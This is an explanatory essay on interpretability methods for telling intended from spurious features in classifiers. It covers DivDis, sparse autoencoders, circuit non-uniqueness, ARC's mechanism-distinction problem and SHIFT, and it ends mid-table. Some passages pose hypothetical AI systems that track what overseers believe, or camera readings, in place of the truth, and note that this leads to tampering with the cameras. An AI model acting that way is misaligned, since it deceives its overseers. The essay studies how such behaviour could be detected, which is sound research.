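# Selecting the Intended Feature by Inspecting Model Internals Rather Than Behavior

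## Two concepts that fit the same training data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Developers usually make one by training it. They collect examples, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and let an algorithm adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A good match shows that the classifier has found a rule that fits the examples, but often a second rule fits them equally well, and the match doesn't show which one the classifier uses. Its answers won't reveal this until it receives an input for which the two rules give different answers, and by then it may be in use. Some researchers hope to find out earlier by examining the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. This approach is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

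Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, described an example in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* in which a classifier is trained on photographs of people. Every photograph of a smiling person is labeled "happy" and has the word HAPPY written across it, and every photograph of an unsmiling person is labeled "sad" and has the word SAD written across it. The classifier can get every label right either by looking at the face or by reading the word.

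| Face | Word on the image | In the training data? | Answer from the face | Answer from the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | HAPPY | yes | happy | happy |
| not smiling | SAD | yes | sad | sad |
| smiling | SAD | no | happy | sad |
| not smiling | HAPPY | no | sad | happy |

Both rules score 100% on the first two rows, and would do so on any number of new images of those two kinds, so the usual check on held-out data can't distinguish them. They always disagree on the last two rows, so if later images are an even mix of all four kinds, the wrong rule will score 50%. Which rule is wrong depends on the developer's purpose. A developer who wants to recognise emotions needs the face rule, while one who wants to extract text from pictures needs the word rule.

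A *signal* is a property of the input that a model can use to decide (here, the expression or the word). The *intended signal* is the one the developer wants the model to use. An *unintended signal*, which researchers often call spurious, predicts the training labels, but the developer does not want the model to use it. The two rules in the table are rival *concept extensions*, which agree on the training data but differ on other inputs. Images from the first two rows are *ambiguous data* because both extensions give them the same labels. Images from the last two rows are *disambiguating data*. They count as labelled if someone has supplied the right answer.

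The same defect occurs naturally in real data sets. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin chest drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who matter most.

The same problem arises with agents. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. However, they missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored coins would have. So a model may follow some blend of two extensions, which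 the table simplifies by putting them in separate columns.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong calls the step from the second row of the table to the third *model splintering*. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) explain it through human concepts in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote. They argue that, outside mathematics, a concept stands for a bundle of correlated properties, and that it splinters when those properties stop occurring together and the old label fits less well. In their example, doctors before the twentieth century could define death by a stopped heart, because it went together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain and was the easiest of the three to check. Surgeons later learned to stop a heart and start another, so a police AI that used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

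Armstrong has also given the idea a formal shape. A model of the world is a triple M = {F, E, Q}, where F is a set of properties, E the set of environments in which the model holds, and Q a probability distribution that predicts some properties from others. A refined model M\* has environments E\*, and a map q leads from some of these, E\*₀, back to the environments of the coarse model. Suppose the coarse model has a reward R, a score for how good an environment is. A refactoring of R is any reward R\* on the refined model with

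R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)) for every e\* in E\*₀.

The condition constrains R\* only on E\*₀. In the smiling-face case, E\*₀ contains the matching images but not the crossed ones. "Reward smiles" and "reward the word HAPPY" are both legitimate refactorings, but they contradict each other on the crossed images. The reward splinters when two *natural* refactorings disagree in this way. Without the requirement that they be natural, every reward would always splinter, because one could always invent a refactoring that arbitrarily reverses the reward for a single object. Armstrong doesn't define "natural" formally, and in the AXRP interview he was unsure whether the formalism would be useful as more than a thinking tool.

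The remedy is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending the concept across the break while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. This involves generating the possible extensions and then choosing among them. Armstrong has worked mostly on generating them, because that has to come first and because for some concepts (he gives liberty as an example) there may be no unambiguous choice.

Generating candidate extensions is harder than the smiling-faces example suggests. In the interview, Armstrong described images that show a zero above another zero, labelled "zero", or a one above another one, labelled "one". People see two signals, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero also predicts the label, as does every other stroke, so the labelled data support hundreds of extensions. Unlabelled data narrow them down. If a zero often appears above a one,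 the useful split is between top and bottom, but if the halves of a single digit start to vary separately, the useful split is elsewhere.

One way to choose between extensions is to ask a person. Another option is to pursue a cautious mixture, for instance by adding the logarithms of the rival rewards so that neither can fall near zero. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objected that two extensions can be exact opposites in new circumstances, in which case no mixture satisfies both. Armstrong granted that the mixture was a placeholder and works poorly for strictly opposed values, though he thought one could ignore reversals that no evidence supports. A classifier has less room for compromise because it must either give a smiling face with SAD written across it a single label or decline to label it.

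Aligned AI turned the smiling faces into a public benchmark, HappyFaces. An algorithm receives labelled images of the two matching kinds and unlabelled images of all four kinds, and must produce both classifiers. The task gets harder as crossed images become rarer in the unlabelled set. In the company's best reported result, both classifiers stayed above 90% when crossed images made up 10% of that set. In *CoinRun* (2023), the company claimed that its agent ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) also solves the coin problem. The evidence is one simplified example, reported by the company itself.

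### Asking for labels where the rules disagree

The usual way to go through both stages is to train several classifiers that fit the data by different rules and then obtain a few labels. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, takes this approach. They begin with all functions whose error on the training distribution stays below a small bound ε, so the training data give no reason to prefer one of these to another. They then take unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used, and treat two functions f and g as the same if f(x) = g(x) for every such input x. This leaves a much smaller collection, whose members differ on inputs the classifier is expected to meet.

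To find such functions, DivDis trains one neural network with several *heads*, small output layers that share the rest of the network and each give their own answer. Training minimises

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ).

The first term is each head's error on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled data, which measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's. The method minimizes mutual information rather than rewarding disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer disagrees completely but still uses the same signal. An optional third term stops a head from giving the same answer to every input. After training, the method ranks the unlabelled inputs by how strongly the heads differ, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head with the most correct answers. Lee and colleagues used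 two heads and 16 labels by default, though a single label was enough in one of their experiments.

They tested DivDis on Waterbirds, pictures of land birds and water birds, after removing from the labelled data every bird shown on a mismatched background, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They scored *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a classifier handles worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, while an ensemble of two independently trained models reached 34.8%. Using the same label queries to choose the better of the independently trained models raised this only to 36.0%. Evidently neither model had learned to classify by the bird, and label queries can only select among extensions that have already been generated.

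DivDis has mixed results when the correlations are milder. On the standard version of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it scored 55.0% on the worst group. The rival method JTT scored 81.1% when its developers could tune it on group labels and 40.6% when they could not.

DivDis needs two things that a developer may lack. The first is unlabelled data in which the signals disagree. In Aligned AI's experience, the method works best when they disagree in about half of the unlabelled images. If the situation that separates the signals has not yet arisen, the heads have no data on which to learn to differ. DivDis also needs someone who knows the right answer. Such a person is easy to find for bird images, but there may be nobody when the model has information that its overseers lack, as with a classifier that might be tracking either what is true or what people believe to be true.

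Lee and colleagues offer a way to choose between the heads without labels from outside the training data. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image on which a network's output depends. In their task, each input joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and both halves predict the label. On a single training image, where the two heads gave the same answer, Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one head and the photograph for the other. A person who knows that the photograph is the intended signal can then choose the head that relies on it. But the method had already needed unlabelled crossed inputs to make the heads differ, and the two signals were in separate halves of the picture. A map of regions is much less useful when both signals are in the same pixels or the same sentence.

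### Behaviourally identical classifiers

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, stripped the problem down to the part that no output can solve. Take a task with a full distribution of inputs D and an ambiguous part of it, Dₐ. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are *behaviourally identical* relative to Dₐ if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for all x drawn from Dₐ.

Only one of the two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, reaches its answers in the intended way. The overseer must decide which is more accurate on all of D, and may draw samples from Dₐ and inspect everything the classifiers compute on them. A single labelled example (x, y) on which C₁ and C₂ differ could reveal the answer, so the overseer may not use such examples.

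Marks chose classifiers because two classifiers can give identical outputs even when they have learned different concepts. A good and a bad chatbot will never produce exactly the same text, so the realistic worry with chatbots is that the overseer cannot judge which text is better. With identical outputs, Marks does not have to specify how good the overseer's judgement is.

The problem has two versions. In the *hard* version, the overseer has no task inputs from outside Dₐ. In the *relaxed* version, she has such inputs, including some on which the classifiers disagree, but no labels for them. In the smiling-faces example, the overseer in the relaxed version could look at a smiling person marked SAD and see that C₁ and C₂ differ, whereas in the hard version she would not see that such images exist. Both versions allow other unlabelled data, such as the large body of text used to pretrain a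 language model. Marks would rather see progress on the hard version because he doubts that developers will reliably have many inputs from outside Dₐ.

DivDis fits neither version when it uses label queries, but it fits the relaxed version if Grad-CAM replaces them. It cannot be applied to the hard version because C₁ and C₂ agree on every available input and are therefore the same function under Lee and colleagues' definition. They can be distinguished only by their internal computation.

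### Activations, sparse autoencoders and ablation

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. We can read all of them for any given input, but they are hard to interpret individually because a single number often responds to several unrelated things.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite the activations in more readable pieces. Write a for the list of activations at one place in the model. The SAE approximates it as

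a ≈ b + f₁(a)v₁ + f₂(a)v₂ + … + fₘ(a)vₘ.

Here b is a fixed offset, each vᵢ is a fixed direction (a list of numbers as long as a), and each fᵢ(a) is a number, zero or positive, that gives the amount of that direction present on this input. In the common design the SAE computes these amounts as f(a) = max(0, Wa + c), with W and c learned in training. The dictionary of directions is large, usually with many more entries than a has numbers. During training the SAE minimises

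‖a − â‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ(a),

where â is its approximation of a. The first part penalises a poor copy. The second penalises the use of many directions at once, so that on any one input almost all the fᵢ are zero. An *SAE feature* is one direction vᵢ together with its activation fᵢ on each input. The features come without names. To guess what one stands for, a person looks at the inputs on which it is most active and at the outputs it makes more likely.

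*Ablation* means setting an internal unit to zero, or to its average value, and running the rest of the network from there. Zeroing an SAE feature means replacing a with a − fᵢ(a)vᵢ. If the classifier's answers change, it was relying on that feature. Ablation can also be used to repair a classifier. In SHIFT, a method from Marks et al., a person inspects the SAE features the classifier relies on and ablates those she judges irrelevant to the task.

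Ablation can show that a feature matters to the answer, but the feature's name comes from the inputs that activate it. If all of those inputs are ambiguous, the name may be too, which is a version of the original difficulty. A feature active on every smiling HAPPY image and on nothing else could stand for either signal. A collection of general text or images probably contains examples where the signals disagree, so using one to interpret the feature would bring the hard version of the problem closer to the relaxed one.

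Marks does not think his own results depend on this. Some of the features in his experiments were active only on female pronouns, and he expects that a person could have seen this from the ambiguous data alone. Those data could not rule out that such a feature is active on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse. He considers that hypothesis a bit crazy, and for a small model he is probably right. He also concedes that ruling out such hypotheses might become a serious problem with larger models and subtler behaviour.

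## What theory says a model's internals can settle

Suppose an overseer wants to know which rule a happy/sad classifier has learned. Let h₁ be the hypothesis that it uses the face, h₂ the hypothesis that it uses the word, and B the answers it gives on ambiguous images. Bayes' rule gives her odds once she has seen those answers:

P(h₁ | B) / P(h₂ | B) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(B | h₁) / P(B | h₂)].

Both rules give the same answers on ambiguous images, so the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. If she believes that networks learn printed words more easily than expressions, she will lean towards h₂ from the start, and nothing in B will correct her if she is wrong.

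Now she looks inside and makes an observation z, for example that the answers change when she ablates a particular SAE feature. The odds become

P(h₁ | B, z) / P(h₂ | B, z) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(z | h₁) / P(z | h₂)],

where both probabilities of z take B as given. If z is four times as likely in a model that uses the face, odds of 1 to 3 become odds of 4 to 3. If z is equally likely in both, it is worthless, however suggestive it looks.

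Inspecting the network gives the overseer z but not the ratio, because the ratio depends on how often z would appear in networks that had learned the other rule. She can get the ratio by assuming something about how networks implement such rules, for instance that only a classifier that reads the word will depend on letter detectors. She can also train many other models whose rules she can check, and count how often z appears with each rule. Or she can run unlabelled text or images through the model to learn what the ablated feature responds to when the two signals occur apart. She would still have to assume that a classifier that depends on a letter detector is probably reading the word, but that assumption is fairly safe.

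An experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how a result can mislead when nobody estimates the denominator. The experiment used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to recover the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. It then repeated the procedure on 100 untrained copies of BERT with random weights. Probe performance on the trained model did not differ significantly from performance on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend. The probes' success was therefore weak evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

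### What inspection has to find out

Inspection involves three separate questions: which internal units the model's answer depends on, what each of those units represents, and which of the represented signals the developer intended.

Ablation can show that a model depends on certain neurons without showing what information they carry. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, because zeroing them hurt its answers to questions about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 cut the lead of the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. These activations are nearly constant from question to question, so although the model needs the neurons, there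 is no sign that they carry information about any particular capital.

To find out what a unit represents, the overseer must relate its activations to something outside the network. She must either compare the two on inputs or argue from the unit's role in the computation.

Inspecting a network cannot settle which feature its developer intended. Two developers could have the same network, with the same correctly named features, when one needs the word rule and the other needs the face rule. The first should keep the letter detectors and the second should remove them. No measurement of the network can show which rule is needed, so somebody has to judge what the task requires. This is often easy. A radiologist will say at once that a chest drain is not a collapsed lung. But a wrong or vague idea of the task will lead to a poor choice of feature even if the interpretation of the network is perfect.

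Complete knowledge of behaviour would not settle which rule is the intended one either. *Learning human preferences* defines black-box knowledge of an agent as the full map from inputs to outputs, in any circumstances. An overseer with that map could look up the classifier's answers on crossed images and learn which rule it uses without inspecting its internals. She would still need to know the developer's purpose to tell whether that rule was the right one. Internals are of interest because, in practice, she knows the outputs for only some inputs.

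### The case for internals and the regress objection

In most proposals for supervising capable models, the overseer gets the models to produce different outputs, then judges which is better with some aid, such as a debate between the models or a breakdown of the work into steps she can check. She cannot do this when the outputs are identical, as in Marks's problem. She must instead judge a model by whether it reaches its outputs through the intended cognition, an approach Marks calls cognition-based oversight.

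He thinks this will sometimes be easier because the unintended route may include steps that the intended route doesn't need. Imagine a classifier that should report whether the contents of a vault are safe, but has learned to report whether the vault's cameras will show them to be safe. The two reports agree as long as nobody tampers with the cameras, but the bad classifier depends on the cameras for every input, even when nobody has tampered with them. Dependence on camera features is therefore much more likely if the classifier has learned the unintended report than if it has learned the intended one, so the likelihood ratio is far from 1 even with only inputs on which the two reports agree.

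Marks also states the main objection to his own proposal. For example, a classifier of factual statements that is meant to track what is true may instead track what intelligent people believe. SAE features are named mostly from the inputs that activate them, so a feature for truth and a feature for belief will look alike if intelligent people believe all the true statements available and none of the false ones. Inspecting the feature then leaves the odds between the two interpretations unchanged, and the overseer's question about the feature is as hard as the original question about the classifier. A feature is itself a function from inputs to numbers, and it is not guaranteed to be easier to understand than the model that contains it. Marks expects his method to fail completely in this case, which later experiments on truth and tampering examine in several ways.

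Marks does not consider the regress objection conclusive, because in his experiments with gender and profession the features were easy to interpret even though the classifier's behaviour on ambiguous data did not reveal which concept it was using. This is probably because the features divide the two concepts into small pieces. A classifier gives one answer per input, whereas a dictionary of features gives thousands of graded activations, many of them tied to something narrow like a pronoun. If the unintended signal consists of such pieces, a person can recognise them. The regress remains a problem when the rival concepts share all their recognisable pieces. Even truth and belief might differ in some recognisable piece. One reader of Marks's proposal suggested that a feature for how clever the questioner is would be a warning sign if it influenced which answer the classifier gave, rather than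 how it phrased the answer.

Marks proposes resolving this by interpreting a feature through its role in *circuits*, the networks of units and connections that carry a computation from input to output. In the smiling-faces case, a feature active on every happy image could get its input from detectors for the curve of a mouth or from detectors for the strokes of an H. Those earlier features are closer to the pixels and less ambiguous, so the regress may end there. For truth and belief, it is much less clear what difference to look for in the earlier features.

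Marks and his co-authors have automatically catalogued thousands of feature circuits, but he calls the effort slapdash and says some of the behaviours it covers are not obviously real. He leaves open whether knowing every circuit a feature takes part in would help anyone understand the feature.

### Whether unlabelled data determine the units

An SAE learns its directions from activations alone, without anyone specifying which properties to look for. Researchers had already studied this kind of learning under the name *disentangled* representations, in which each number tracks only one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the data alone cannot determine such a representation.

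Their theorem takes d > 1 factors s = (s₁, …, s_d) that are statistically independent, so that their density is a product, p(s) = p(s₁) × … × p(s_d). There are then infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the space of factors to itself such that

f(s) has the same distribution as s, and ∂fᵢ/∂sⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

The second condition means that every component of f(s) changes when any single factor changes. For any process that turns s into images, a second process can start from f(s), undo f to recover s, and produce the same images with the same frequencies. A learner who sees only images therefore cannot tell which process produced them, and a representation that separates the factors of one process will mix the factors of the other.

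For example, if two factors s₁ and s₂ are independent standard normals, then so are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The factors' distribution therefore gives a learner no basis for treating s₁ and s₂, rather than these combinations, as the basic units.

This result applies to arbitrary data and a learner with no inductive bias. Locatello and colleagues note that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit. An SAE has such a bias because its training penalises using many directions at once. If s₁ and s₂ are usually zero and rarely active together, their sum and difference are both active whenever either factor is, so the penalty favours the original pair. The theorem therefore does not show that SAEs fail on trained networks, but it does show that their success depends on an assumption. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal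 claims in interpretability, states this assumption as the requirement that the dictionary recover the model's true basis rather than an arbitrary rotation of it. The paper also assumes that the features do not break down into simpler ones.

Ambiguous data create another problem, which the theorem does not cover because it assumes independent factors, whereas the smile and the word HAPPY always occur together. (Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without independence but did not prove one.) The sparsity penalty would push an SAE trained only on ambiguous images to merge the two signals the overseer wants to distinguish, because using one direction for signals that always occur together incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Training the SAE on a broad collection of images avoids this if the collection contains smiles without captions.

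The same study also includes experiments on trained networks, though small ones on simple images. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets and scored them against the true factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. No measure that could be computed without the true factors reliably identified the good models.

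They also tried choosing the settings on data where the factors were known. With a new seed but the same data set and score, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9% when the score changed as well. An overseer who estimates her ratio from other models should expect the estimate to quickly become less useful as those models become less like hers.

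Methods that share a mistaken assumption can agree on the wrong units, so finding the same features with several methods is weaker evidence than it seems. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes whether methods agree with each other from whether any of them recovers the true factors.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Identifying a feature by its role in a circuit is only as reliable as the identification of the circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of interpretability single out one circuit. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these, they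 found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for a place in the network that implements it. They tested each place with *interchange interventions*, which take an internal value from a run on one input, insert it into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried two different algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly, in a combined total of 159 places.

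As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation.

These are toy networks, and language models may not have the same problem to the same degree. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. Yavuz tested pretrained language models on questions that require two steps, such as one whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question about the main character usually made the models answer with the intermediate step. Yavuz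 then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Among the questions where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such alternatives were rarer when the model was confident, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. The study is small, but it suggests that non-uniqueness also occurs outside toy networks.

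This matters to the overseer only if equally good explanations disagree about which signal the model uses, because she does not need to recover the whole algorithm. She would reach the same verdict on any two circuits that begin with a mouth detector, whatever gates come after it, so most of the 85 XOR circuits could differ in ways that are harmless to her. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives some reason to worry. It varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, although circuits that differ in function may still use the same signal.

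### What interventions add

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which several explanations fit a network equally well until further interventions rule some out. The network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B and outputs Y = A or B. Zeroing either unit alone leaves the output equal to X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore explain the behaviour equally well, and choosing the smallest doesn't help because A and B are interchangeable. But if the experimenter sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas {B} predicts 0. The corresponding test on B rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}. In general, adding interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly but never enlarge it.

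The example carries over to the happy/sad classifier if A detects the smile and B detects the word HAPPY. The two units always agree on ambiguous images. Zeroing either one alone changes nothing, so an overseer who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that the classifier relies on neither. She can instead take an image of an unsmiling person marked SAD and set B to the value it has on HAPPY images. The units now disagree, which never happens in the data, and the answer flips to "happy". She learns how the classifier handles such a disagreement without needing a crossed image or a label.

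This is an advantage over watching outputs, but it depends on knowing which units to set. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that separate them. An artificial combination of activations may also switch on pathways that are inactive in normal use, and the result would then misrepresent how the model ordinarily works.

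Interchange interventions also lose their force if the analyst may read the activations in any way she likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied *alignment maps*, which re-express a layer's activations as new variables so that some of them can stand for the steps of an algorithm. They proved that if the map may be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that

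- the possible inputs are countable;
- every layer preserves all information about the input;
- every layer can still lead to any of the outputs;
- the network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network and the algorithm give the same outputs.

On ambiguous images, the face rule and the word rule both meet the condition on outputs. If those images are the only inputs and the other conditions hold, both rules align perfectly with the classifier, whichever one it uses. The test then gives the same result under h₁ and h₂, so it does not change the odds.

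The theorem shows that such a map exists, but does not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. The map may have to exploit complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, which Sutter and colleagues describe as extreme overfitting. Still, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, they learned maps that achieved near-perfect alignment with language models that had random weights and could not do the task. By contrast, linear maps approached perfect alignment with the largest model they tested only once its training was complete. A restriction to linear directions, which SAEs also make, can therefore yield information about a trained network, provided the network stores the relevant concept in that form.

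### Telling two mechanisms apart efficiently

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for alignment methods that work even in the worst case, has raised a more basic difficulty. Two mechanisms might produce the same output with no feasible way to compute which one produced it. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with a test for prime numbers.

To run the Fermat test on a number n, pick a random a smaller than n and check whether

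aⁿ ≡ a (mod n),

that is, whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. A prime always passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Numbers without a repeated prime factor pass for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. If n is prime, its only prime factor is n itself, so the condition holds trivially. For 561 it holds by coincidence: 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test gives the same output for two quite different reasons.

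Someone who knew only the Fermat test might form the concept "prime" to explain why numbers pass, and then search for a passing number with some further property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search will return a Carmichael number, which passes the test but isn't prime. ARC worries about a similar problem with an AI that predicts a camera will show smiling people, either because people will be smiling or because someone will have tampered with the camera. If tampering is easier than making anyone happy, people who choose actions based on that prediction will end up choosing ones that lead to tampering.

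The Rabin–Miller test is a better test for primes than the Fermat test. It uses the fact that, modulo a prime n greater than 2, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1. Modulo 561, 2²⁸⁰ ≡ 1 but 2¹⁴⁰ ≡ 67, so 67 is another square root of 1 and 561 is not prime. But the Fermat test does not lead automatically to this improvement, and mathematicians had the weak test long before they had an efficient strong one. A training process might likewise find a mechanism that predicts well but never find the procedure that tells the mechanism's two cases apart.

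ARC knew of no function that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. Still, it put the chance at "maybe" 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible circuit, including those from number theory, so a failure to find counterexamples is limited evidence for it. ARC also acknowledged that an exotic counterexample might interest only theorists. None of this shows that a trained classifier's reliance on a word or a pronoun is hidden in this way.

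An efficient way to distinguish mechanisms would still not identify the intended one. ARC hopes to treat the mechanism behind good-looking outcomes in training as normal and to flag outputs produced differently. This assumes that the intended mechanism was at work in training. The assumption fails for a happy/sad classifier that has relied on the word from the start. Relying on the word would count as normal, so its output on a crossed image would not be flagged.

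If efficient discrimination is impossible, the problem extends well beyond interpretability. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations would not help, because no amount of training can produce an efficient discriminator if none exists.

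## Editing classifiers by removing features a person judges irrelevant

Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) is an attempt to choose between two signals by inspection, in a much easier case than truth and belief. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They inspected the SAE features that the classifier relied on, removed those they judged irrelevant to a person's job, and checked whether the classifier could then recognise male nurses and female professors.

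The method needs labelled ambiguous data, a classifier trained on that data, and SAEs for the underlying network. Removing features may also disturb the classifier's use of the intended signal, so an optional last step is to train the classifier further on the same ambiguous data.

### Finding the features a classifier relies on

Let C(y|x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the right label y for a biography x, and let m = −log C(y|x) be its loss. An SAE feature with activation a has the *indirect effect*

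IE = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x),

where do(a = 0) means that the experimenter ablates the feature by setting its activation to zero. If the effect is positive, the classifier does worse without the feature. In other experiments, Marks and colleagues use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and replace the activation on one with the activation on the other. Doing that here would require pairs of biographies that differ only in gender, which the ambiguous data do not contain.

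Calculating the effect exactly takes a separate run of the network for every feature, and the SAEs for the smaller of the two models in the experiment have more than half a million. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate it from the gradient ∂m/∂a, the rate at which the loss changes when the activation changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives this rate for all the features. The simplest estimate extends it in a straight line to zero:

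IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (0 − a).

A straight line can be badly wrong if the loss curves. Suppose that the log-odds the classifier gives to the right label happen to equal a, and that a = 4. The loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᵃ), or about 0.02. Without the feature it would be 0.69, so the true effect is about 0.67. But the loss is almost flat at a = 4, and the straight-line estimate is only 0.07. Averaging the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between zero and the actual activation is more accurate:

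IE ≈ −a × (1/10) × Σₖ ∂m/∂a at the activation ka/10, for k = 0, 1, …, 9.

This gives 0.77 in the example. On real networks, Marks and colleagues found that the straight-line estimate was usually good but too low in the earliest layers. Averaging helped a lot there, so they used the average. They summed each feature's estimated effects over all the words of a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the features whose average effect was above a threshold that Marks describes as arbitrary.

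The full method also estimates how strongly each feature affects later ones. The features and these connections together make up a *sparse feature circuit*. Marks and colleagues tested such circuits on grammar, for example on whether a model continues "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" or "do". They measured the *faithfulness* of a circuit C in a model M as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

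Here m is the model's preference for the right verb, m(C) is its average when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average value, and m(∅) is the average when everything in the model is fixed this way. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. About 100 units explained most of the performance of the language model Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for the larger Gemma-2-2B. When the units were neurons, explaining even half took around 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

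Marks and colleagues acknowledge that these figures overstate how good the features are. Their circuits also include *SAE errors*, the parts of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Each error counts as one unit but is a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. Removing the errors in the main stream of activations between layers severely disrupted the models. SHIFT leaves the errors in place, so any information about gender that they carry survives the editing.

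### Professors and nurses

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public data set with labels for both profession and gender. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set, which Marks and colleagues kept for testing, has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

They built one classifier on Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, and another on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with over two billion. For each, they averaged one layer's activations over all the words in a biography and fitted a logistic regression, the classifier's *head*, to these averages. They left the language model itself unchanged. For Pythia they chose the layer that did best on held-out ambiguous data. On Gemma many layers did equally well, so they used the balanced set to pick the layer whose classifier generalised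 worst. They say they did this to leave the most room for improvement. They did not use the balanced set to choose which features to remove, but Gemma's starting figures are a worst case.

The search found 67 influential features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. To interpret them, Marks and colleagues used Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages of general text where a feature is most active and the words it directly makes more likely. One feature was active on words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In all, they judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to a person's profession.

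The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, in percent. "Worst" is worst-group accuracy on profession.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst: Pythia | Worst: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
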